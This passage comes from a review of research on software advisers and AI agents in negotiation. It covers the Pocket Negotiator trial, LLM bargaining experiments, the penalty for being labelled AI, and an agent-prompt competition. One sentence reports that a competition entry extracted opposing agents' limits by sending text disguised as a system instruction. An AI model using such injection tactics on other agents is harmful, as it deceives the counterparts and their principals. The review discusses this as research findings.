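Schoop and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for each pair's style of communication, and found that supported pairs had lower joint scores than unsupported ones. They treat this finding with caution because the unadjusted averages were identical. The extra friendly and integrative talk could have made up for some harm from the scores, or the result could be due to chance, as there were only 32 agreements to analyse.

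There are two possible reasons why scoring helped the turbocharger pairs but not these. The first is the case, which the researchers had designed to be highly conflictual, with very little common ground on the main issues. The second is the software. Negoisst showed each user only what an offer was worth to that user, whereas the generator in the turbocharger experiment took account of the other side and displayed three specific contracts. This difference could matter because, as the machine example showed, packages that score much the same for the buyer can be worth very different amounts to the seller.

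In *Shall We Dance?*, Gettinger, Koeszegi and Schoop (2012) compared a table, a history graph and a "dance graph", which plots each offer by its value to both parties. Graphs encouraged more integrative behaviour than tables, and information about the opponent's preferences led to better outcomes, even though the displays did not recommend anything.

An adviser may also help without information about the counterpart if it proposes complete offers. Vahidov, Chen and Kersten (2013), in *Experimental Assessment of Agent-Supported Electronic Negotiations*, evaluated eAgora, whose agent works from its user's preferences alone. People negotiated more effectively with the agent, particularly when the task was complex. Support is therefore probably weakest when software only scores offers for its own user, and stronger when it either reveals something about the counterpart or proposes packages the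 user had not thought of. This conclusion comes from comparing experiments with different cases and participants, and nobody has tested it by adding these features one at a time.

### One adviser, three groups of students

The trial of the Pocket Negotiator shows how much the benefit can vary with the user. Aydoğan and Jonker had 80 students negotiate the same job contract twice, once with bidding support and once without, with the order balanced across students. The students played the applicant and bargained over salary, working hours, home working, a lease car, a permanent contract and career development. A program called Deniz played the employer, and a copy of it produced the bidding suggestions. The results therefore concern the applicant's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and not the joint gain.

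| Students | Number | Teaching on negotiation | Score without support | Score with support | Better / worse with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | One lecture | 0.438 | 0.515 | 19 / 2 |
| Industrial engineering | 22 | None | 0.421 | 0.440 | 10 / 8 |
| Business administration | 34 | A course | 0.544 | 0.565 | 16 / 8 |
| All | 80 | | 0.478 | 0.516 | 45 / 18 |

The gain from the software was significant for all 80 students together, but when the groups were analyzed separately, it was significant only for the computer scientists. The business students did better without the software than the computer scientists did with it. A course in negotiation may therefore help more than a software adviser, but the groups came from different universities and may have differed in other ways.

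The engineers may have gained little because, unlike the other groups, they had not watched a ten-minute demonstration of the program or practised with it for a quarter of an hour. Engineers who began with support scored 0.375 in their first negotiation, while those who began without it scored 0.457. This difference is weak evidence, because there were only 11 students on each side and two engineers never reached a deal in either session. It fits an early complaint about these systems, that inexperienced users found them hard work.

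The software's whole advantage came from the second session, in which students with support averaged 0.544 and those without it 0.456. In the first session, the averages were 0.490 with support and 0.503 without. Aydoğan and Jonker attribute this to mental fatigue: the first negotiation tired people out, and the software made up for it in the second. People may also benefit from an adviser once they know the case, and do worse when they lose a tool they have just learned to rely on. Under either explanation, the trial provides no evidence that first-time users of the program do better than first-time negotiators without it.

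The effect on the offers was much larger. Students made about ten offers per negotiation, of which about 2.4 were efficient without support and 5.9 with it. Yet the average score rose by only 0.04, because an efficient offer need not be a good one for the person who makes it. A buyer who concedes by clicking from one efficient package to the next can still concede too much.

### Advice that people did not use

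Users of the Pocket Negotiator could press a button for a suggested offer at any time, and did so an average of 2.2 times in a negotiation of up to ten rounds. Computer scientists pressed it once on average and business students nearly four times, which is surprising if one expects novices to rely on advice and trained negotiators to ignore it. The students made more use of the other aid, a graph with ready-made efficient offers. They clicked on these offers 6.7 times on average, often just to see what they were. Nine of the 80 students used neither aid.

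Aydoğan and Jonker calculated that a student who requested a suggestion in every round and sent it unchanged would have scored 0.58. The adviser and the employer both ran the same program, Deniz, so this is the score Deniz gets when it negotiates with itself. No student did this. The advice that students did use raised the average from 0.478 to 0.516, a gain of 0.038, and following every suggestion would have added another 0.064.

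But 16 students with support scored 0.58 or more anyway, 13 of them from the business group, and so did 12 students without support. For these people, following every suggestion would have been no improvement and in some cases a loss. (The figure of 0.58 is also specific to this opponent. Advice from Deniz might do better or worse against an employer who bargains differently.)

In the questionnaire, students reported altering some suggestions and sometimes conceding more than the program advised. Aydoğan and Jonker suspect that the students found the advice too stubborn. The students had no private knowledge to justify overriding it, because the researchers had supplied every preference that counted towards the score. Presumably they were guessing how the employer would react, or they disliked driving a hard bargain, even against a machine.

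Aydoğan and Jonker conclude that negotiators used support more effectively when it was pushed, meaning it appeared without their asking, than when they had to request it. They recommend that designers push support, but their evidence is weaker than the recommendation implies. Everyone in the supported condition saw the pushed aids, which were a graph of past offers and bars rating each draft for both sides, so nobody had the button without these aids. The researchers concede that they could not directly trace the effect of the pushed aids.

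The 71 students who used at least one of the aids that required a click averaged 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the nine who used none. However, the students chose whether to use these aids, and the nine may have been less interested in the exercise. The safest conclusion is that people pick an efficient offer from a graph in front of them about three times as often as they ask for a suggestion. That is useful to a designer, but the difference may be due as much to the layout as to showing advice unasked.

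The designers of eAgora had already chosen unprompted advice because asking for the right help takes technical and analytical skill. Vahidov and colleagues found that their agent improved negotiations, but the comparison was with having no agent. A proper test of unprompted advice would give two groups the same suggestions, automatically in one group and on request in the other. It would also have to count bad suggestions, since unprompted advice is harder to ignore even when it is wrong.

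### How many issues a person can follow

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, looked for the point at which people begin to need help. Thirty-two people each played a tenant negotiating a lease with a landlord played by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Each person negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues, first without support and then with it. Every issue had seven options, so there were 343 possible leases with three issues and 823,543 with seven.

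Without support, the tenants' results held up with as many as three issues, then dropped by about one standard deviation between three and five issues and by about as much again between five and seven. The landlord was dealing with the same growing number of leases.

The support was a grid with a row for each issue and a cell for each option, coloured green according to how likely the landlord was to accept the option and how good it was for the tenant. The program estimated the landlord's preferences with a version of the Bayesian method described earlier. It began by treating all seven options as equally likely. When the landlord proposed one, the program multiplied that option's probability by 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and the others' by 0.1, then rescaled the results to add up to one. If a consistent landlord proposes the fourth option, that option rises to 40 per cent, the third and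 fifth rise to 20 per cent each, and the remaining four fall to 5 per cent each. If the landlord repeats the proposal, the fourth option rises to 64 per cent. The full version also allows for erratic behaviour and for options that the landlord has avoided. A separate bar showed how close the parties were to agreement and whom the likely terms favoured.

With this display, the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added, and the joint payoff was higher. Deals also came closer to the best available ones, and this improvement grew with the number of issues, from 0.09 payoff units with one issue to 5.5 with three, 8.9 with five and 12.4 with seven. This agrees with Vahidov and colleagues' finding that advice helps most with complex tasks. People also backtracked less and made smaller, more frequent concessions.

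Everyone did the four unaided negotiations first, so practice on the same landlord may explain the improvement seen with the display. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai defend this order by arguing that people who had seen the display could not go back to negotiating as if they had not. That is a fair reason not to reverse the order, but a second group that negotiated all eight times without the display would have avoided the problem. The benefit grew as the task got harder, but this does not rule out practice as the cause, because practice might also help most where the task is hardest.

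The paper also contradicts itself about whether the display shortened the conversations (in the results section) or lengthened them (in the discussion). The statistics for people's confidence are identical to those for their sense of time pressure, to the second decimal, presumably because of a copying error. The payoff results do not depend on either problem, but a replication would make them more convincing.

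### Satisfaction does not keep pace

In these experiments, better deals often failed to please the negotiators. When Gettinger and colleagues compared displays, information about the opponent improved outcomes but made negotiators less satisfied, probably because they could compare their results with the opponent's. A buyer who gets 65 points may be pleased until the screen shows that the seller got 70. Negotiators who see the efficient alternatives also learn what they failed to get, and Goh and colleagues thought their tools had raised people's expectations in much this way.

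If that is the reason, lower satisfaction isn't entirely a bad sign, because the system has accurately shown people that they missed a better deal, and they may use that information next time.

In the Negoisst experiment, negotiators with scores were no more satisfied with the outcome or the process than the others, which makes sense because their deals were no better. But they were less satisfied with the social side, such as whether the counterpart had listened and whether they had enjoyed working together. Schoop and colleagues suggest that people with scores put more effort into the relationship and so became more aware of its problems. A simpler explanation could be that more of their messages were negative, as a share of the total. The difference in social satisfaction only just passes a one-sided test with 37 sets of answers, so it is weak evidence.

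Support can sometimes raise satisfaction instead of lowering it. Tenants in Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's experiment were less frustrated and more satisfied with their strategy when they had the display, especially when there were many issues to negotiate. Their counterpart was a machine, so they had no relationship to damage, and the task was exhausting without support. People may like support more when it saves them work than when it shows them how the other side is doing.

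Users' opinions of the software are a poor guide to how much it helps them, so a firm that relied on a user survey could easily keep a system that doesn't work. Aydoğan and Jonker asked their students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the Pocket Negotiator improved their outcomes. The engineers, who had gained almost nothing on average, gave it 4.9, the highest rating of the three groups. The computer scientists, who had gained most, gave it 4.5. The business students gave it 3.8, which indicates slight disagreement, although twice as many of them had done better with support as had done worse.

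### Advice before the talks begin

Some recent software helps people prepare for a negotiation but does not advise them during it. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Trucey, a chatbot the researchers built for people who want to ask their boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Trucey asks about the boss's personality, gives advice in small steps and then plays the boss in a rehearsal. The researchers randomly assigned 267 people to Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a handbook with the same negotiation theory as Trucey. All three groups spent the same amount of time on the task.

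Surprisingly, people's sense of empowerment, which includes feeling competent and having some influence, rose by 0.26 points with the handbook but only 0.04 with either chatbot. Readers also rated the handbook easier to use than Trucey, at 80 out of 100 compared with 74.

Fear of negotiating fell most with Trucey, by 0.19 on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.10 with the handbook and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. Duddu and colleagues call the difference between the two chatbots significant, but a t-value of 1.8 would miss the usual two-sided threshold. Willingness to start a negotiation increased by similar amounts in all three groups. Every group prepared in some way, so that increase may be due to the advice or just to spending half an hour thinking about the subject.

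The researchers' interviews with 15 other people suggest that the handbook may have succeeded because readers could see all of the advice at once, go back over it and decide for themselves what to use, whereas the chatbots delivered it in wordy fragments. The interviewees valued the chance to rehearse an awkward conversation, which a handbook doesn't offer. A sensible product would probably combine a handbook with chatbot rehearsal.

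None of these participants went on to negotiate, so the trial measures how ready they felt, not what they could get in a negotiation. The engineers' high opinion of the Pocket Negotiator is a reason to distinguish between the two. The trial does weaken the assumption that personal, conversational advice must be better than the same advice on paper.

### Students and borrowed preferences

Most of the negotiators in these experiments were students, as in negotiation research generally. Schoop and colleagues defend using students by citing a 1986 comparison by Neale and Northcraft, in which experts and students performed differently but responded to the experimental conditions in the same way. In the Pocket Negotiator results, however, students who had taken a whole course gained 0.02 from support and those who had attended a single lecture gained 0.08, so professionals might gain even less.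 Real contracts, though, tend to have more issues than these cases, and support seems to help more when there are more issues, which could make the gain larger. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

The incentives also differed, as the turbocharger negotiators earned cash for good scores, whereas the Negoisst participants received the same course credit whatever they agreed. This may partly explain the missing gain, because software that points out a slightly better deal is of little use to someone who has no reason to want it.

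The assigned preferences are a more serious limitation. In practice, users can enter the wrong weights, as the buyer in the machine example did, but in the experiments the points were correct by definition. The Pocket Negotiator's users also had accurate and complete information about the employer's preferences, although the researchers told them it was an estimate. These trials therefore measure how much the software helps under favourable conditions, and a buyer who has to guess both sides' weights should expect less help.

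The same arrangement makes overrides look worse than they would in real negotiations. The score depends only on facts the software has, so a student who rejects a suggestion cannot be acting on a fact it lacks. A real buyer may know that the seller's factory is about to close for a month, or that the sales manager always cuts the price by another five per cent in December, and may be right to ignore the recommendation. The experiments show that people leave a lot of good advice unused, but cannot show how much bad advice they would have caught.

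## Experiments in which software negotiates by itself

Students who used the Pocket Negotiator did not follow much of its advice. An autonomous agent avoids this problem by sending its own offers, but the person it represents loses the chance to catch a mistake. Experiments on autonomous agents measure the combined effect of these two differences. Their results can support three claims that are easy to confuse: that agents outperform the people they negotiate against, that agents create more joint gain than people do, and that people are better off delegating to an agent.

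Suppose an agent negotiates for the buyer of the machine and closes the 90–40 deal. It has clearly beaten the seller, but it has created no more joint gain than the 65–65 package, since both deals total 130 points. Whether the buyer is better off depends on what they would have got in person. A buyer who would have settled for the middle setting on every issue, worth 50 points, gains 40 points by using the agent. If the buyer would have got the 90–40 deal anyway, the agent has only saved them some time.

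*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) applies a similar distinction to supply-chain contracts. It compares language-model agents with the theoretical result for negotiators who reason perfectly about each other's private information. The comparison shows where an agent creates value, where it gives value to the counterpart, and where it destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. An agent that gives value away can score very well if joint gain is the only measure.

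### Tough and yielding agents against students

In *An experimental study of software agent negotiations with humans* (Vahidov, Kersten and Saade, 2014), software agents sold a computer to university students. Each agent used one of five tactics: conceding late, conceding steadily, conceding early, switching between styles, or matching the buyer's concessions. A control group of human sellers negotiated the same sale. Most types of agent closed more deals than the human sellers and got better terms. Agents that conceded late got the best terms, and agents that conceded early closed the most deals.

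Because it had a control group, this experiment provides evidence on whether a seller gains by delegating, as well as whether the agent beats the buyer. However, the agents outperformed students, and a firm with trained salespeople might gain less. In another experiment, from 2003, agents called AutONA bargained with people over price and volume and did not significantly outperform them.

Three years after the computer sale, Vahidov, Kersten and Yu examined in *Human-Agent Negotiations* how an agent's toughness interacts with the complexity of the task. Their agents sold mobile phone plans to students without knowing the students' preferences, and each negotiation had either five or ten issues to settle. The agents used four styles. Two, called competitive and compromising, resembled the Boulware and conceder tactics described earlier. The other two switched from one of these to the other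 during the talks.

| Agent's style | Talks that ended in a deal | Seller's score per deal | Seller's score per negotiation | Buyer's score per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 53.6% | 73.7 | 39.5 | 6.7 |
| Compromising | 87.0% | 46.7 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| Compromising, then competitive | 75.9% | 51.9 | 39.4 | 18.5 |
| Competitive, then compromising | 66.1% | 50.5 | 33.3 | 15.7 |

Competitive agents earned far more per deal, but almost half of their negotiations failed. If failed talks count as zero, competitive and compromising agents earned nearly the same for their principals. According to the paper's abstract, the compromising-then-competitive style was the best on average, but the purely compromising style is slightly ahead in the results table. Buyers averaged 33 points against a compromising agent and 7 against a competitive one, so the two sides' combined total per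 negotiation was 74 points with compromising agents and 46 with competitive ones.

The same can happen in the machine example. A delegate that wins the 90–40 package half the time, and otherwise falls back on the buyer's outside alternative of 40, averages 65 points for the buyer. The buyer would do equally well with a delegate that always settles for the 65–65 package. The seller would average 40 points with the first delegate and 65 with the second, and a buyer who expects to need this seller again should care about the difference.

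The best style also depended on the number of issues. With five issues, competitive agents averaged 46.5 points per negotiation and compromising agents 41.2. With ten issues, the competitive average fell to 30.1, while the compromising average fell only slightly, to 39.2. More issues give the parties more to trade but also leave buyers with more to work out, and fewer of the ten-issue negotiations ended in a deal.

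A tough strategy works even less well when the buyer can choose another seller. The phone buyers could not, but in a 2012 experiment one buyer negotiated with three sellers at once and awarded one contract. Compromising agents reached agreement more often than human sellers, while competitive agents won no contracts.

Averaged over all styles, the agents selling phone plans scored 38 points per negotiation and the buyers 19, and Vahidov and colleagues note that the agents achieved twice as much as the people. But people only played buyers, always against an agent seller, so the gap may be due partly to the role or to the way the two scales were built. The researchers also left out 386 of the 754 participants because making no more than one offer suggested that they weren't taking the task seriously. Some of them may have left because they saw that the agent was asking too much.

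### A language model across the table

The agents in those experiments followed fixed curves. In March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 participants at the University of Osaka play ten rounds of bargaining each for *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* A third played against other people, and the rest played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed.

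In each round, two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could accept it or make a counteroffer, and the first could accept that or make a final offer. If the second player refused the final offer, both got nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points kept only 60 per cent of their value and the second player's only 40 per cent.

Game theory predicts a lopsided result if both players care only about their own points. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100, which after two delays would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. To match this, the second player's counteroffer must give the first player 60 points, worth 36 after one delay. That leaves the second player with 40 points, worth 16. The first player can therefore open by offering 16, and the second has nothing to gain by refusing, but hardly anyone in the experiment offered so little.

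| | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.4, whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 human opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Games without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Person's average payoff when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
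| Person's average payoff when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

In the last column, each participant's pay had a 50% chance of depending on what the AI had earned in the same role against someone else. Points given to the AI could therefore become another participant's money, though the experimenters did not point this out.

People offered less to the model than to other people, and a possible human beneficiary did not make them more generous. It did make them more willing to accept a poor offer, presumably because refusing could cost a real person money. The condition with a possible beneficiary is the closest to commercial delegation, where someone always receives what the agent earns. The size of the increase in acceptance is uncertain because the simple test behind it treats each decision as independent, although only 26 people in each group made the decisions.

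A principal represented by GPT-5.4 in the weaker second seat would have received a smaller share than a person in that seat. People who moved first took 62 per cent of the total payoff against the model and 57.5 per cent against another person. The gap arose partly because people offered the model less, but the model's replies did not help. It refused about one opening offer in six, and in its typical counteroffer it kept about 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, that discounted amount was less than the offer it had just refused. People often made the same sacrifice when they refused, perhaps to punish an unfair offer.

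Neither side earned anything in 11 of the 130 games between two people, compared with 5 of the 520 games between a person and the model. Fu and colleagues found that people reached deals earlier when the model's earnings might go to a person, but otherwise found no significant difference in timing between opponents.

Other tasks may suit a language model better. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and could only exchange structured offers, the model suppliers obtained higher prices at the retailers' expense.

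### The cost of being labelled as AI

People may treat an AI negotiator worse because of how it bargains or because they know it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, separated these explanations with an experiment in which people made every decision. The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, bargained in groups of three, and the screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI. Participants did not know which label their opponents saw for them, so a person's label could affect only how others treated that person.

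Each group of three divided 12 points by moving around a grid where each cell stood for a possible division. Any two players could close a deal by staying on the same cell for ten seconds, and the deal could give the third player a share or nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels, and one round chosen at random determined each participant's bonus.

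In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled Human. Players labelled AI were included in 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled Human. When included, players labelled AI earned £0.873 on average, while those labelled Human earned £0.996.

The two groups were included 85.9 per cent of the time on average, so the £0.123 difference in payoffs among included players accounts for about £0.106 of the gap per round. An included player earned about £0.93, so the 4.7-point difference in inclusion accounts for another £0.044. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of the gap to worse terms and 29 per cent to exclusion. A marketplace operator who checked only whether AI representatives were getting deals would miss most of the penalty.

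The difference was already present in the opening offers. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labelled AI discriminated too, since they also believed they were facing one machine and one person. The payoff gap remained when all three players joined the deal. It was £0.223 per round in groups with two Human labels and £0.117 in groups with two AI labels, and it did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

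People who treated AI players worse did not clearly gain from it. In two-player deals, people who faced one AI and one human opponent kept 5.37 points when they partnered with the AI and 5.26 when they partnered with the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For principals, the most important part of the experiment is how it described the AI. Half of the groups read that some players might be autonomous AI agents. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, so a person stood to gain from its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues expected a smaller penalty for delegates, but the gap was £0.148 per round with delegates and £0.160 with autonomous agents. After adjustment, the estimated effect of the description on the gap was close to zero, with a confidence interval from £0.084 smaller to £0.069 larger. The data therefore do not rule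 out that describing the AI as a delegate halves the penalty, but they give little reason to expect it.

In both the three-player game and the Osaka experiment, people offered less to an AI even when somebody else would receive the money. The results seem to conflict because a human beneficiary made people more accommodating in Osaka. But there the beneficiary made people more willing to accept offers and hardly changed the average offer, while most of the penalty in the three-player game came from the terms.

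A negotiator who takes a program's advice in private avoids this penalty, because the counterpart sees only a person making offers. If the same program negotiates as a delegate, the counterpart usually learns that an AI is bargaining and may offer less. In the three-player game, players labelled Human earned 21 per cent more than players labelled AI. If the penalty is a fixed proportion, a visible delegate would have to bargain 21 per cent better than its principal to earn as much. A firm could hide the delegate behind an employee's name, but that would deceive the counterpart.

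Private advice from AI avoids the penalty for delegating as long as the counterpart doesn't know about it. Bahmani (2026), in a dissertation at York University in Toronto, argues that knowing a negotiation partner has used AI acts as a social signal, and that women and men respond to it differently. A negotiator whose counterpart finds out may therefore face some of the same reactions as one who delegates.

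The 18 per cent figure should not be applied directly to ordinary contracts, because the players could not talk and the third player gave everyone an easy way to avoid the supposed AI. About 9 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI opponents were real. Godazgar and colleagues also cite experiments in which the difference between human and AI partners was smaller or undetectable, for instance when the agents behaved fairly.

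### Groups of agents compared with groups of people

When agents negotiate only with other agents, human prejudice against them no longer matters, and the question is whether they find the available gains. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, only with each other, and then had groups of software agents trade among themselves from the same starting positions.

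Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everybody and served as money. For every other colour, each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1. If blue chips are worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, each blue chip the first sells to the second creates 70 cents of surplus, and the price in green chips determines how they split it. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, and the human participants kept their gains as a cash bonus.

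The researchers compared each group's surplus with the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without making any player worse off. With three colours, people reached 59 per cent of this maximum and agents running on GPT-4o reached 62 per cent, a negligible difference. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 per cent across the versions of the game. Both models date from May 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but lighter models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which could not reliably propose valid trades.

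The best results, between 74 and 80 per cent, came from Bayesian agents that the researchers had programmed for this game. In each turn, these agents chose the trade with the highest expected gain:

$$\text{expected gain} = \text{gain if accepted} \times P(\text{at least one player accepts})$$

Suppose an agent values red chips at 80 cents and is deciding how many green chips to offer for ten red ones. It initially treats every value between 10 cents and $1 as equally likely for each of the other two players, and assumes they will accept any trade that leaves them better off.

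| Green chips offered for ten red | Gain if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $4.50 | 48% | $2.15 |
| 8 | $4.00 | 56% | $2.22 |
| 9 | $3.50 | 63% | $2.19 |
| 10 | $3.00 | 69% | $2.07 |

The agent offers eight green chips, although it will be refused 44 per cent of the time. If both players refuse, it infers that red chips are worth more than 40 cents to each of them and makes a better offer. The real agents behaved similarly. They asked for more chips than they gave and were often refused.

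The agents' success depended on who they negotiated with. Bayesian agents accept any trade that benefits them, however lopsided, but people often do not. Human participants tended to propose swaps of equal numbers of chips, and many said they had tried to be fair. If an agent asks people for ten chips and offers eight, far fewer might accept than it calculates.

The GPT-4o agents, by contrast, often offered more chips than they asked for in return, in extreme cases five for one, and sometimes proposed trades that left them worse off. Other GPT-4o agents usually accepted, so the group as a whole did about as well as a group of people. Some agents traded chips away early and then lacked them for a better trade later.

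A generous agent gets back much of what it gives away when it negotiates with agents like itself, but its generosity would mostly benefit the counterpart if that were a person or a Bayesian agent. The GPT-4o results therefore show that a group of such agents can match the joint gain of a group of people, but not that anyone should use one to negotiate with strangers. The Bayesian results show that a program written for one well-defined game can find more of the available surplus than people do, at least when every player uses it. They don't show that the agents would beat people in direct negotiation.

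### The people who write the instructions

In the chip experiment, the researchers wrote the prompts for every language-model agent. In practice, each principal would write their own, and some would write better ones than others. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car for them. Other people negotiated the same sale directly.

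The seller could get $18,000 for the car as a trade-in, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal at any price in between created $4,000 of joint value, and no deal created none. Participants wrote their agents one set of instructions for each role and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting the instructions. They earned a bonus based on the surplus their agents obtained, so everyone had the same aim. In principle, using agents on both sides might have made the results more uniform.

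Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. When the researchers matched agents with different opponents, the results still varied with who had written the instructions. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. A numerical summary of the instructions' wording explained about 63 per cent. The two figures overlap, because a person's characteristics could influence the agent only through what that person wrote.

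Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency", and distinguish it from bargaining skill. Some differences between groups of people reversed when agents did the negotiating. Delegating may hurt a good negotiator who writes vague instructions and help a timid one who writes clear instructions. Better models made little difference to these results, which suggests that the problem lies at least as much in how people instruct the agent as in the agent's ability.

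Designers may be able to reduce this inequality. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, the AI interviewed each person about their wishes and their instructions for the negotiation, so they at least did not have to write instructions from scratch. Support systems similarly collect preferences through questions and ratings.

The car sale provides little evidence about whether agents create more joint gain, because price was the only issue. Two agents could lose value by failing to agree, but they could not find a trade across issues that people would have missed. The sale is more informative about each principal's choice of whether to delegate. If results depend this heavily on the instructions, some people who delegate could lose a lot even if delegation brings a gain on average.

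### A competition among negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) examined what good instructions for negotiating agents contain. The researchers invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for the agents. 278 people designed 451 agents, which negotiated with one another 180,098 times. Some tasks were sales in which only the price was negotiable. The others were a rental agreement and an employment contract, each with several issues to trade off. The agents competed in February 2025, so the models they ran on are now nearly two years old or older.

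Many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to MIT Sloan, the business school whose researchers led the project. To find out, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, rate every prompt for warmth and dominance on scales from 0 to 100. Warmth meant friendliness and understanding towards the other party, and dominance meant firmness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. They then estimated

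$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Warmth}_i + \beta_2\,\text{Dominance}_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the result of agent $i$ in negotiation $j$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ gives the change in the result that goes with one more point of warmth, at the same level of dominance.

Warmer agents earned more across all negotiations, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and their advantage in creating value disappeared. They did better overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they did so less often.

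The phone-plan agents faced the same trade-off with human buyers, where those that conceded early got lower prices but made up for it by closing more deals. A friendly agent can still hold out for a high price. But the warm agents also settled for less, so some of their success may come from conceding more, and their warmth may have contributed less than the headline result suggests.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes several AI agents that negotiated with one another. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did well on every measure of value and satisfaction. The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote out its aims, the importance of each issue and its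 walk-away point before each negotiation. Another strong entry tricked opposing agents into revealing their limits by sending what looked like a system instruction, a tactic unlikely to work on a person.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980, in which "nice" strategies did best in a repeated game of cooperation. The parallel is loose because Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to stop cooperating, whereas the ratings in the competition also reflected an agent's tone. The entrants also wrote their own prompts, so those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing prompts in general. A firmer test would give two agents instructions that differ only in warmth and have both negotiate with the same opponents.

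The satisfaction scores came from the agents themselves. The researchers checked such scores against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.58, so the machine ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ratings. The warmth result also may not hold for agents that negotiate with people. In a 2011 experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, people who knew they were facing a machine conceded more to an agent that expressed anger than to one that expressed happiness.

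The competition is large, but it does not compare agents with people. Its results help a principal who has already decided to delegate and wants to know how to instruct the agent. They cannot show whether two people would have found better deals or whether the principal should have negotiated in person.

### What the agent replaces

Whether a principal gains from delegating to an agent also depends on what would happen without one. A large firm may never negotiate with thousands of its small suppliers because the staff time would cost more than the likely saving. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that agents can extend bargaining to such suppliers. Even an agent that does somewhat worse than a skilled employee may be worth using there, since no employee would have negotiated those contracts. But a flaw in the agent then affects all of them, many more than one poor human negotiator would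 handle.

For a deal that a person would negotiate anyway, the agent has to do better than that person, and most of the experiments don't compare the two directly. The 2014 computer sale comes closest because agents and people sold to the same kind of buyer, but its agents are much older than today's language models. The chip experiment had all three negotiators in a group delegate at once, so each principal's gain depended on the other two delegating as well.

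The principal could also keep control and use the same software as an adviser. The people in Qian and colleagues' trading groups and Fu and colleagues' bargaining games had no adviser, so both studies compare software with unaided people. The experiments on advice suggest that people with good support would have done better, at least in negotiations with several issues.

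## An experiment with the same model as adviser, coach and delegate

A fair comparison between a well-advised person and an autonomous agent needs the same software in both roles. Otherwise the agent may do better only because it runs on a better program. Suppose the program recommends that the buyer of the machine propose a middle price, fast delivery and a short warranty. If the buyer sends this and every later recommendation unchanged and on time, the seller receives the same offers that a delegate would have sent, and the deal is the same.

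With identical software, then, there are only a few ways for the results to differ. The person may change a recommendation, never ask for one, or run out of time. The other side may also respond differently, for instance because it knows that software is making the offers. (Language models vary a little from run to run, but this averages out over many games.)

### How the experiment worked

Zhu and colleagues recruited 243 people to play the chip-trading game described earlier, in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games in random order, one with access to an adviser, one with a coach and one with a delegate. In each game, each player made three offers and answered six. On every turn, players chose whether to use the AI or act alone, and they couldn't see whether the others were using it.

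All three roles ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025. Zhu and colleagues gave it a detailed prompt and constrained its output to a fixed format, and only seven of 2,519 queries failed. Groups made up entirely of these agents outperformed groups of people, but the researchers did not tell participants how good the model was.

The adviser and delegate were about as closely matched as two roles can be. They received the same account of the game and produced the same kind of output, but the game software displayed the adviser's output and carried out the delegate's. The first line of each prompt also described a different role, and the coach's first line asked it to sharpen the player's skills.

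### What the groups gained

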